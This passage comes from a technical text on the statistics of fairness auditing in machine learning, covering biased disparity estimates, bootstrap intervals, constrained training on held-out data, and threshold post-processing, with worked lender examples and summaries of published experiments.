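Errors in opposite directions cancel on average in the signed difference between two measured rates, but not in the absolute difference, which is therefore too large on average. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculated this bias exactly for a rate of 0.50 in the larger group and either 0.50 or 0.55 in the smaller one.

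| People counted | Bias if the true disparity is 0 | Bias if the true disparity is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| 100 and 400 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

The bias is largest for the fairest models, so it can hide the benefit of a fairness constraint. If a constraint reduced the true disparity from 0.05 to zero, the average disparity measured on test groups of 100 and 400 would fall only from 0.061 to 0.045, about a third of the true reduction.

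Averaging over several test sets does not solve this problem. In Ceross and Zhu's example, averaging over ten periods reduced the standard deviation by about two-thirds but left the bias unchanged, so the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value. With groups of 500 and 2,000, a common type of 95 per cent interval contained the true change in disparity in only 12 per cent of 2,000 simulated audits.

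With many groups, the usual measure is the highest rate minus the lowest, which tends to pick out the groups with the largest sampling errors. Suppose every group has 100 people and a true selection rate of 0.30, so the true disparity is zero. The measured disparity still averages about 0.05 with two groups, 0.11 with five, 0.14 with ten and 0.17 with twenty. A developer who adds age bands to an analysis by sex may therefore see the disparity rise even if the model's true selection rate is the same in every band.

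*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six summaries of differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, the ratio of the two, and the average distance from the mean. In simulations with about 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six were too high on average.

### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues proposed a correction for one of the six, the variance of the rates across groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. The correction estimates that excess and subtracts it:

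corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) Σ rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ,

where K is the number of groups. If the result is negative, they replace it with zero.

With two groups, the formula subtracts the squared standard error from the squared disparity and takes the square root. If the lender measured a selection rate disparity of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.024, the corrected value would be √(0.0016 − 0.00056), or about 0.032. A measured disparity of 0.02 would be corrected to zero, but this would not prove that the model is fair, because a model with a moderate disparity could also produce that measurement.

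The correction fails if a developer applies it unchanged inside a bootstrap. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test cases with replacement and recalculating the result. Each resample adds sampling error to that already in the original data, so the amount to subtract is nearly twice as large. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected version subtracts the average of 2rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ − rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ². They tested it on 100 simulated groups with about 5,000 people in total. The table shows how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true variance.

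| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

One study trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the differences excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

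A developer can't compare the corrected variance directly with ε, because ε limits the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which is on a different scale. The corrected variance is better suited to checking whether groups differ at all, or to comparing characteristics that divide people into different numbers of groups.

### Occupation predictions from small samples

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) show in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* how few people a disparity can depend on in practice. They drew samples from a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies, 50 at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000), keeping the share of women in each occupation constant. For each sample, they trained a new language model on 70 per cent of the biographies to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, and tested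 it on the rest. This gave 200 models in total.

The disparities varied more as the samples got smaller. Among surgeons, 15 per cent of whom were women, most models had a lower true positive rate for women. But some models trained on the smaller samples had a higher rate for women, so a developer with a single small sample could have reached the opposite conclusion. The test sets contained an average of 41 predicted surgeons at the smallest sample size and 903 at the largest.

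Jourdan and colleagues report that, with little data, the difference in selection rates was much more stable than the other two measures they used. They give its variance as about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for true positive rates and 0.2 for predictive parity, which compares how often a prediction of "surgeon" is correct for each gender. (The paper's text attaches the 0.1 to selection rates as well, which must be a misprint.)

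These figures make more sense as standard deviations. A test set from a sample of 10,000 biographies contains about 15 female surgeons and 87 male ones, and the models classified roughly three in ten of them correctly. The standard error of the difference in true positive rates is then 0.13, close to the reported 0.1. Measurement error alone could therefore explain most of the spread, even though each sample also had its own model, which could add to the variation.

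The formula also explains why selection rates were steadier. Their denominator is all the women in the test set instead of the 15 female surgeons, and a rate close to zero has a small variance. Jourdan and colleagues recommend selection rates for small samples but acknowledge that the measure also has to suit the application. A stable difference in selection rates does not measure whether the model misses female surgeons more often than male ones.

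### Debiasing methods over 100 splits

If a disparity varies this much, a single test cannot reliably show whether a method for reducing it works. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested three methods on 100 splits of each dataset, using ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. Each round divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

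The methods were:

- Reweighing, which gives training records weights that make group and outcome independent.
- Equalised odds post-processing, which changes some of a trained model's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the groups' error rates.
- NLinProg, the researchers' own post-processing method, which can target other fairness measures and several at once.

All the classifiers were random forests with default settings. The nine experiments used four measures:

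| Rate compared between groups | Datasets |
|---|---|
| False omission rate: share of people with a negative prediction whose true outcome is positive | German Credit, bank marketing, loan defaults, Framingham heart study, medical expenditure |
| Predictive parity: share of positive predictions that are correct | Adult |
| False positive rate | COMPAS, Communities and Crime |
| False negative rate | Student performance |

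The researchers compared the ratio of the two groups' rates in the debiased models with the ratio in the original classifier. None of the methods consistently achieved parity, and in four experiments (Adult, loan defaults, the heart study and medical expenditure), no method reached it. Results varied widely in almost every experiment, and many debiased models were less fair on test data than the originals. Accuracy usually fell. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was typically about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

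Agrawal and colleagues conclude that debiasing methods often overfit, but their main results cover only test data, so they do not show how much fairness the models lost between training and testing. The test sets were also small. Each German Credit test set had 100 people. If these formed two equal groups, each with a rate of 0.30, the standard error of the difference between the rates would be 0.09. With a standard error that large, a method can appear to make a model less fair by chance.

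Some of the failures may also have occurred because equalised odds post-processing does not target false omission rates or predictive parity, the measures in six of the nine experiments. It could therefore fail on them even with unlimited data. The researchers make this point about a later test on Adult, in which the method made predictive parity worse.

### What the variance theorem covers

To explain the spread, Agrawal and colleagues analyse a combined loss, λ × error + (1 − λ) × φ, where φ is a penalty for the difference between the groups' rates. They prove that, for a sample of m records, the measured loss is approximately normal around its population value, with a variance of V/m. In simplified form:

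V = λ² × (variance of the errors) + (1 − λ)² × (k₀²σ₀²/π₀ + k₁²σ₁²/π₁) + a covariance term.

Here πₐ is group a's share of the population, σₐ² is the variance of a single decision in that group, and kₐ measures how quickly the penalty changes with the group's rate. If λ is 0 and φ is the simple difference in selection rates, V/m is the square of the standard error derived above, because mπₐ is the expected number of people in group a. The theorem requires φ to be differentiable, so it does not cover the absolute difference when the true disparity is zero.

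The theorem assumes a fixed classifier, so it describes measurement error and applies equally to models with and without debiasing. The experiments train a new classifier for every split, so the spread they observe also includes the instability of training. The paper argues that a fairness constraint makes the best decision boundary more uncertain. That may be true, but the theorem does not show it, because it holds the boundary fixed.

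The paper also misstates how the spread depends on group size. It gives a standard deviation proportional to 1/π, but a variance proportional to 1/π implies a standard deviation proportional to 1/√π. If a group's share fell from 20 to 5 per cent, its contribution to the standard error would double, not quadruple. With 2,000 test cases and rates of 0.30, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.026 to 0.047. The researchers tested their prediction on 20,000 simulated records and found that the spread rose as the protected group became rarer. Both formulas predict such a rise, so the general shape of the curves cannot confirm that the standard deviation is proportional to 1/π.

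### Partial debiasing

Agrawal and colleagues use the theorem to argue for partial debiasing, which applies only part of a correction. For reweighing, a strength of one half moves each weight halfway from 1 to its full value, so a weight of 1.4 becomes 1.2. For post-processing, the same strength halves the probability of changing a decision. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, at least one partial correction gave fairer results on test data than the full correction.

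The theorem does not explain this result. The researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance V, but changing λ for a fixed classifier changes the quantity being measured without changing any decisions. Take a model with an error rate of 0.20 and a selection rate of 0.30 in both groups, with group shares of 75 and 25 per cent. The error term is 0.16 and the fairness term is 1.12, so if the covariance is zero, V is smallest when λ is 0.875. This value puts most of the weight on error only because error is easier to measure, and it leaves the model's disparity unchanged. In addition, λ = 1 means ignoring fairness in the paper's theorem but full debiasing in its experiments.

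A more direct explanation is that a full correction can overshoot. It removes all of the disparity in the training data, even though some of that disparity may be due to chance, or it may target a different measure from the one tested. Chance in the test data could also favour partial debiasing if the researchers compared the best of several partial strengths with a single full one. If three partial strengths and the full one were equally good and their errors independent, one of the partial strengths would come out best three times in four. A developer can still tune the strength of the correction, but should choose it on validation data and measure the result on separate test data.

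### Reporting intervals and repeated splits

A confidence interval should show how much of a measured disparity could be due to chance. The simplest 95 per cent interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the lender's 2,000 test cases, the margin is about ±0.05 for the difference in selection rates and ±0.11 for the difference in true positive rates.

This formula fails for very small groups. If a model refuses everyone in a group of two, the estimated variance for that group is zero. For one such group from Adult, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports an interval from −0.204 to −0.192, and the bootstrap gave the same result because every new sample contained the same two refusals. A Bayesian interval, which initially treats all possible rates as equally likely, ran from −0.190 to 0.488. The paper recommends the Bayesian version whenever either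 group has fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals. Some groups are too small for any test. If a model refuses 90 per cent of people overall, refusing everyone in a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

A report also needs to say what the interval holds fixed:

| Procedure | What changes | What the spread includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the test set | Test cases | Measurement error for one model |
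| Retraining on a fixed test set | Training sample or random seed | Instability of the procedure |
| Repeated cross-validation | Training and test cases | Both, mixed together |

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, stress that an interval for a fixed model leaves out the uncertainty that comes from its training data. Such an interval is the right one for judging a model already in use, but it does not show how the next model trained by the same procedure will perform. *Fairness Theatre* states this distinction. Its bootstrap keeps each fitted method fixed and gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.88 for the true positive rate in a group of 42 students. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals over 1,000 test documents for one seed, and a separate summary over five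 seeds.

The type of bootstrap interval can also change an audit's conclusion. A percentile interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the bootstrap results, while a basic interval reflects the ends of that range around the original estimate. Ceross and Zhu compared the two in 2,000 simulated audits, with identical data and interval widths. Switching from percentile to basic intervals raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. They recommend that auditors report how they constructed the interval, the number of people in each combination of group and outcome, each group's rates, and a decision margin fixed in advance.

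Repeated cross-validation can make results look more precise than they are. With 1,000 records in two equal groups and a rate of 0.30 in each, the difference between the groups' rates in one test set of 100 has a standard error of 0.09. The standard error of the average over 100 splits is closer to 0.03 than to the 0.009 obtained by dividing by √100, because the splits reuse the same 1,000 people. Averaging the absolute disparities would also give about 0.07 for a perfectly fair model. It is better to combine the ten test parts in each round before calculating a signed difference, and to label the spread across splits as a standard deviation. Since combining the parts also averages over ten models, the report should include the range of disparities for individual models.

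Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, use a nested bootstrap to account for both retraining and new validation data. The outer loop resamples the whole dataset and splits it into training and validation parts. The inner loop resamples the training part, fits a constrained model each time and measures its unfairness on the validation part. On COMPAS and on data about law students, the measured values centred close to the target, and some exceeded it. These results are less pessimistic than Agrawal and colleagues' findings, although the measure was the share of a model's explanatory power that comes from protected characteristics, not a difference in rates. The procedure may miss some overfitting because it resamples before it splits, so copies of the same person's record can end up in both parts, which splitting first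 would prevent.

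## Enforcing the limit on separate data during training

Training data understate a constrained model's disparity because the training procedure used them to choose the model. One remedy is to fit the model on some of the records and check the fairness limit on others. Cotter and colleagues built this into constrained training in their study of generalisation. Developers usually choose training settings, such as the strength of regularisation, on validation data. The researchers treat the weight on a fairness constraint as another such setting and choose it on validation data too. Their method extends an idea from Woodworth and co-workers, who trained a predictor on one part of the data and used another part to correct its decisions.

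### Two players with different data

The method keeps the two objectives of the proxy-Lagrangian game, but gives each player its own data:

- The model player chooses θ to minimise the weighted sum of the error and the surrogate violations on the training data.
- The weight player chooses the weights λ to maximise the weighted sum of the true violations on the validation data.

Training goes as follows:

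1. Split the available records at random, for instance in half.
2. Give equal weight to the error and to each constraint.
3. Fit θ on the training data with the current weights.
4. Count the model's decisions on the validation data and calculate each violation.
5. Move weight towards the constraints that the model violates, and return to step 3.
6. After the last round, combine the models into a randomised classifier.

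Suppose the lender's target is 0.05, and the current model has a disparity of 0.05 on the training data and 0.08 on the validation data. If both players used the training data, the weight on the constraint would stop rising. If the weight player uses the validation data instead, it measures a violation of 0.03 and keeps raising the weight. Training might end with a disparity of 0.02 on the training data and 0.05 on the validation data. The developer would then have a safety margin of 0.03 on the training data without having to guess its size.

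The standard Lagrangian game is zero-sum because one player minimises the same total that the other maximises. When the model player uses training data and the weight player uses validation data, both can gain at once. For example, if a change in θ lowers the training disparity from 0.06 to 0.04 but raises the validation disparity from 0.07 to 0.08, the model player's total falls and the weight player's total rises. Surrogates already made the proxy-Lagrangian game non-zero-sum, but separate data do so even without surrogates. The usual proofs for zero-sum games therefore do not apply, so Cotter and colleagues adapt the earlier analysis of surrogates.

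### A bound without model complexity

The weight player uses the validation data to choose between models, so the procedure can overfit those data too, but the player has only a few numbers to choose. In the version easiest to analyse, the weights must come from a finite grid. The training data alone determine the model for each grid point, so the validation data are a fresh sample for a fixed list of candidates. The length of that list depends on the number of constraints, not the number of model parameters.

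Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population and validation violations of every constraint differ by less than:

B × √( (m ln(10B̃/τ) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n ).

Here m is the number of constraints, n is the number of validation cases, and τ is a parameter for how accurately the algorithm solves the game. B is the difference between the largest and smallest amounts one person can contribute to the constraint loss. B̃ is the largest size of the error loss and the surrogates.

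A demographic parity limit needs two constraints, one for each direction. With 10,000 validation cases, τ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B̃ = 1, the calculation is:

1. m ln(10B̃/τ) = 2 × ln 1,000, or about 13.8. This corresponds to a grid of up to a million points.
2. ln(2m/δ) = ln 80, or about 4.4.
3. √(18.2/20,000) is about 0.030.

The bound is therefore 0.030 × B, whether the model is a small logistic regression or a large neural network.

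B is large when either group is small. An approved member of group 0 adds 1/p₀ to the difference in selection rates, and an approved member of group 1 subtracts 1/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. The range is therefore 1/p₀ + 1/p₁.

| Share of the smaller group | Range B | Bound with 10,000 validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 101.0 | 3.0 |

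The last row rules nothing out. The surrogates would also grow, but B̃ enters through a logarithm, so the table keeps B̃ at 1. For equal opportunity, the relevant shares are the proportions of people who belong to each group and repaid. In the lender's table, these are 100/300 and 40/300, which give a range of 10.5 and a bound of 0.32.

These bounds are far larger than typical errors. With a 90/10 split and selection rates of 0.30, the standard error of the disparity on 10,000 cases is 0.015. Part of the gap arises because the bound grows in proportion to 1/p₁, while the standard error grows with the square root of 1/p₁. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group separately would reduce the bound for the 90/10 split from 0.34 to about 0.13.

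The bound also doesn't guarantee that the validation violation is close to zero. To guarantee that, the researchers assume that some model satisfies every constraint by a margin, and that the training losses generalise well enough to preserve it. Model complexity therefore affects this guarantee as well as the one on accuracy. In practice, the weight player can detect that a network violates the limit on validation data, but only the model player can correct it, using the training data. If the network already satisfies the surrogate on the training data because it has memorised the labels, a larger weight may change very little.

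A second version of the algorithm replaces the grid with gradient descent, but its proof requires strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2022) later reformulated the constraint itself so that its population version holds with a probability the developer chooses.

### Results on four datasets

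In their 2018 experiments, Cotter and colleagues used two simplified algorithms that have no guarantees. The first is based on the proxy-Lagrangian, and the second adds surrogates and separate data to the standard Lagrangian. They compared each with a one-dataset version that gave both players all the training records. The two-dataset version split the same records in half, so both versions used the same total amount of data.

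The first experiment used a simulated task designed to cause overfitting and required a true positive rate of at least 97 per cent. The two-dataset version consistently came closer to meeting this limit on test data, but made slightly more errors. It helped most with the largest network, which had 100 hidden units, and least with a linear model.

The real tasks had the following sizes and constraints:

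| Dataset | Model | Training records | Test records | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 1,459 | 499 | False positive rate in each of eight racial-composition groups no higher than the overall rate |
| Business matching | Lattice (interpolated look-up table) | 11,560 | 3,856 | The 19 limits on true positive rates and accuracy described earlier |
| Adult | Neural network | 32,561 | 16,281 | Selection rate in each of four race and sex groups at least 80% of the overall rate |
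| COMPAS | Neural network | 4,110 | 2,026 | True positive rate in each of four race and sex groups at most 5% above the overall rate |

The next table gives the first algorithm's results on test data, averaged over 100 runs. The violation is the largest across all constraints, so a negative value means the model meets every constraint with some margin.

| Dataset | Violation, no constraints | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
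|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Business matching | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |

Enforcing the limit on separate data removed most of the violation on COMPAS, about half of it on Adult and all of it on Communities and Crime. Error rates rose by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on these datasets. The second algorithm gave similar results. On COMPAS, for example, the violation fell from 0.029 to 0.006 and the error rate rose from 0.349 to 0.378.

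Separate data did not improve the result on business matching, because the optimiser missed the limit by more. On the data used to set the weights, the violation was 0.026 with one dataset and 0.040 with two. The violation then rose on the test data by 0.047 with one dataset and 0.032 with two, so both versions ended with about the same violation. With the second algorithm, separate data barely changed the violation, from 0.042 to 0.041, but raised the error from 0.232 to 0.267.

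The loss of accuracy probably comes partly from fitting the model on half as many records. On COMPAS, the two-dataset network had a lower training error than the one-dataset network (0.154 against 0.216) but a higher test error, which is a sign of more overfitting. The experiments do not include a one-dataset model trained on half the data, so they cannot separate this effect from that of a stricter constraint. The researchers chose networks larger than the tasks needed because such networks overfit. The benefit of enforcing the limit on separate data should be smaller for a well-regularised model.

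The 100 runs used different random divisions of the training records but the same test set, so averaging them does not remove measurement error. If 200 people in one COMPAS group had reoffended and the model identified 60 per cent of them, that group's true positive rate would have a standard error of 0.035. Much of this error cancels when two methods are compared on the same test set, so that comparison is more reliable than the figure of 0.004.

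### When a network fits the held-out penalty

Held-out data did not help in experiments by Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 223,413 images. They kept a fifth of these for validation and tested the models on 234 other images labelled by radiologists. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. The table shows the AUC gap between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

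| Penalty on the held-out data | Gap on validation data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in average loss | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Demographic parity | 0.008 | 0.054 |

They also trained face recognition models on photographs of celebrities, reserving 10 per cent of the training images for the penalty. Without a penalty, accuracy on test data was 4.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. A penalty with a weight of 1 widened the gap to 6.0 points. The paper states that held-out penalties worsened test fairness in every case, but its appendix shows that a weight of 0.5 narrowed the gap to 4.3 points. A weight of 3 narrowed it to 3.2 points, but only because the model had stopped working, with an accuracy of 16 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women.

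Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the penalty on the held-out data. This is consistent with the results of the two-dataset method, which uses validation data only to determine the constraint weights and the final mixture of models. In the image experiments, the penalty on held-out images changed the network's millions of parameters, so those images became training data for the purposes of fairness.

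The image models were also trained on loss but judged on AUC, and two groups can have the same average loss but different AUCs. The AUC gap rose slightly even on the validation images that the penalty used, and the researchers call the penalties "bad proxies" for it. In the two-dataset method, by contrast, the weight player counts the same decisions that the constraint limits. A penalty with a fixed weight also sets no target. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the balance that a penalty strikes between accuracy and fairness as opaque, and a hard constraint as easier to interpret.

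The X-ray test set, with about 105 women and 129 men, is too small to settle the matter. If 15 of the women and 20 of the men had a condition, and the AUC were 0.80 for both groups, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 0.09. The model without a penalty had a gap of 0.007 on about 44,700 validation images and 0.047 on the 234 test images, so most of the test gap probably reflects chance or the different labelling rather than unfairness that training could have removed.

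### Fitting only the last layer

If fitting too many parameters to the held-out penalty is the problem, fitting fewer should help. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, a reply to the image experiments. They first trained a network without a fairness penalty, then froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer with the penalty. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the other was to classify people in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, as over 35 or not. The groups in both tasks were men and women. The table gives the equalised odds difference, averaged over 20 runs.

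| Parameters and data used for the final fit | CelebA, training | CelebA, test | UTKFace, training | UTKFace, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, training data, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| Last layer, validation data, no penalty | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Last layer, validation data, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

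On CelebA, training only the last layer with the penalty on validation data removed the gap between training and test disparity. It also cut test disparity by more than two-thirds compared with training the whole network, while accuracy fell from 91.4 to 90.1 per cent. Measurement error is too small to explain the difference, as in the earlier experiment on this task.

On UTKFace, the gap between training and test disparity also disappeared, but only because the training disparity rose. The test disparity was no lower than with the whole network. The balanced data, which contain equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome, did reduce the disparity. These data came from both the training and validation sets, so the reduction does not depend on holding records back.

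Mao and colleagues also tried refitting larger blocks of the network on the balanced data. Refitting any block except the input layer largely avoided overfitting, and refitting an early block usually worked best. The number of parameters therefore cannot fully explain why refitting avoids overfitting. Balancing the data and starting from a network trained without the penalty may matter as much.

### Toolkits that enforce fairness on validation data

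OxonFair (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an open-source toolkit, applies the same principle to even fewer numbers, one decision threshold for each group. It takes a trained classifier and chooses the thresholds using validation data. The developer specifies what to maximise, which fairness measure to limit and the value of the limit, and the toolkit searches for the best combination of thresholds within that limit. The search time grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult dataset, it took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

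The researchers compared enforcing the limit on separate data with a method from the Fairlearn package that enforces it on the training data. The table shows the difference in true positive rates.

| Model and task | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, training and validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Random forest, Adult | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
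| Boosted trees, heart attack data | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.029 |

Test accuracy was the same for both toolkits on Adult, and two percentage points lower with OxonFair on the heart attack data. The comparison favours OxonFair because the models used default settings and fitted their training labels perfectly, so the equal opportunity constraint had nothing to correct on the training data. The same was true of the memorising networks that Veldanda and colleagues studied. When Delaney and colleagues required at least 20 records in each end point of the trees, errors on training, validation and test data were broadly similar, which leaves less room for improvement from using separate data.

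One method for images gives the network a second output that predicts the person's group, sets the thresholds on validation data, and then merges the two outputs into one. On CelebA attributes closely tied to gender, the average difference in true positive rates between groups fell from 0.264 to 0.039, and accuracy fell from 86.7 to 85.8 per cent.

The results were weaker for text. The researchers limited the difference in true positive rates to 0.05 on validation data and trained three versions of a hate speech classifier, each to maximise a different measure of performance. On test data from Twitter, with men and women as the groups, the differences were 0.085, 0.021 and 0.073, compared with 0.214 for the original model. Two of the three versions exceeded the limit. Inferring gender from short messages is difficult, so the researchers repeated the test with each person's recorded gender.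 All three versions then exceeded the limit, with differences of 0.060, 0.056 and 0.130. They conclude that the main obstacle was the small number of positive examples, which makes the true positive rates unstable on both the validation and test data.

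## Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing fits a correction to a trained model's decisions, ideally on separate data. OxonFair does this with group thresholds. The correction is usually only a few numbers, so it has little room to overfit, but those numbers can still be unreliable when a group is small.

### Choosing thresholds and flipping probabilities

A developer who wants to correct a model with thresholds proceeds as follows:

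1. Train a model that gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment.
2. Score a separate set of people with known groups and outcomes, called the fitting data below.
3. Calculate each group's rates at every possible threshold.
4. Choose the combination of thresholds that makes the fewest errors while keeping the disparity within the target.
5. Apply each group's threshold to new applicants.

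Suppose the lender's 300 past borrowers are the fitting data and the original threshold is 0.50 for everyone. Group 0 keeps that threshold, which gives it a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold for group 1.

| Threshold for group 1 | Repaid, approved | Defaulted, approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | True positive rate difference | Correct decisions, both groups |
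|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 28 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 239 of 300 |
| 0.45 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 238 of 300 |
| 0.40 | 32 of 40 | 16 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 236 of 300 |

With an equal opportunity limit of 0.05, the lender would choose 0.45 and lose one correct decision. Exact equal opportunity requires 0.40, but then the false positive rates differ by 0.07.

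Moving a threshold changes the true and false positive rates together, so thresholds alone may not achieve exact equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow some decisions to be changed at random. With two groups, a correction that uses only a person's group and the original yes-or-no decision is defined by four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision. Finding the best four is a small linear optimisation problem.

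In the example, the lender could set group 1's threshold to 0.45, then refuse each approved applicant in group 0 with probability 1/15 and approve each refused one with probability 1/60. Group 0's true positive rate becomes 0.80 × 14/15 + 0.20 × 1/60 = 0.75, and its false positive rate stays at 0.20, so both rates match group 1's. The average number of correct decisions falls to 233. The random changes make group 0 worse off without helping anyone in group 1.

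### Why a few fitted numbers overfit little

Let t be a group's true positive rate, p₁ the probability of approving someone the model originally approved, and p₀ the probability of approving someone it originally refused. The corrected rate is p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)t. If the measured value of t is off by e, the corrected rate is off by (p₁ − p₀)e, which is never larger in size than e, so the lender can search every pair of probabilities without increasing the worst error. But each of the 20 candidate models described earlier had its own chance error, so testing more models produced more false passes.

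Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a single measured rate is likely to be from the true rate. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the same limit holds for a group's rates at every possible threshold at once.

The rates still have sampling error, and as in a test set, most of it comes from the smaller group. At the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45, the difference in true positive rates has a standard error of 0.079, mainly because only 40 people in group 1 repaid. If the fitted difference is 0.05, the difference in the population could easily be 0.13.

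### Training under a limit, then correcting

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, combined constrained training with a correction for equalised odds, an approach that the two-dataset method later extended. On one half of the data, their procedure finds the model with the fewest errors among those with a small training disparity. On the other half, it fits the four flipping probabilities under a second small limit. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population disparity of the result is at most:

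C × √( ln(1/δ) / nP ).

Here n is the number of records, C is a fixed constant, and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the lender's table, that combination is group 1 borrowers who repaid, with a share of 40/300. Model complexity affects the corresponding bound on errors but not this one. The researchers also construct a case in which the first step alone leaves a population disparity that grows with the number of candidate models.

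The required sample size grows at the same rate as the size needed to detect a disparity. For a fixed classifier and the lender's group shares, their formula gives a worst-case requirement of about 310,000 records to distinguish a disparity of zero from one of 0.05 or more with 95 per cent confidence. By the standard error formula, about 12,000 records would be enough for the true positive rates alone.

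The first step is computationally intractable for almost any useful type of model. A developer would have to use an approximate method instead, which would invalidate the guarantee on accuracy. The guarantee on disparity would still hold, because it depends only on the second step.

### Whether a correction alone is enough

Woodworth and colleagues show that omitting the first step can ruin accuracy, even if the second step secures fairness. In one version of their example, half of all applicants repay. Belonging to group 1 predicts repayment correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one other feature does so 80 per cent of the time. Among people with the same outcome, this other feature is unrelated to group.

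A classifier trained only to minimise errors ignores the feature, approving everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The correction can then use only group membership. It can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which makes half of all decisions wrong. A classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 20 per cent.

Keeping the model's probability estimates solves the problem in this example:

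| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, probability of repayment | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Group 1, probability of repayment | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Thresholds of 0.2 for group 0 and 0.8 for group 1 approve exactly the people who have the feature. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which a limit on complexity forces the model to use only group, so its scores contain no information about the feature. Strong regularisation, which helps prevent overfitting, can therefore discard information that the correction needs.

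They also prove that completely removing a disparity of α adds at most α to the error rate. Constrained training can therefore limit how much accuracy is lost in the correction. If it first reduces the population disparity to 0.05, the ideal correction lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that these counterexamples did not arise in their data. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, five of which were US census tasks with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. For each dataset, they combined standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods and tried 50 random settings of every combination. They then took the most accurate model for each dataset and fitted group thresholds on validation data for a range of equalised odds limits. On test data, this model matched or beat all the others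 at every level of disparity, within 95 per cent confidence intervals.

Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in earlier comparisons of post-processing with other fairness methods. Post-processing usually had to achieve exact equality while the other methods were allowed some deviation from it, and the methods often started from models of different quality. To correct for the second flaw, they "unprocess" each model by choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy with no fairness limit, which shows how good its scores are. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after this step came from a fairness method. Such methods can therefore still help by producing better scores.

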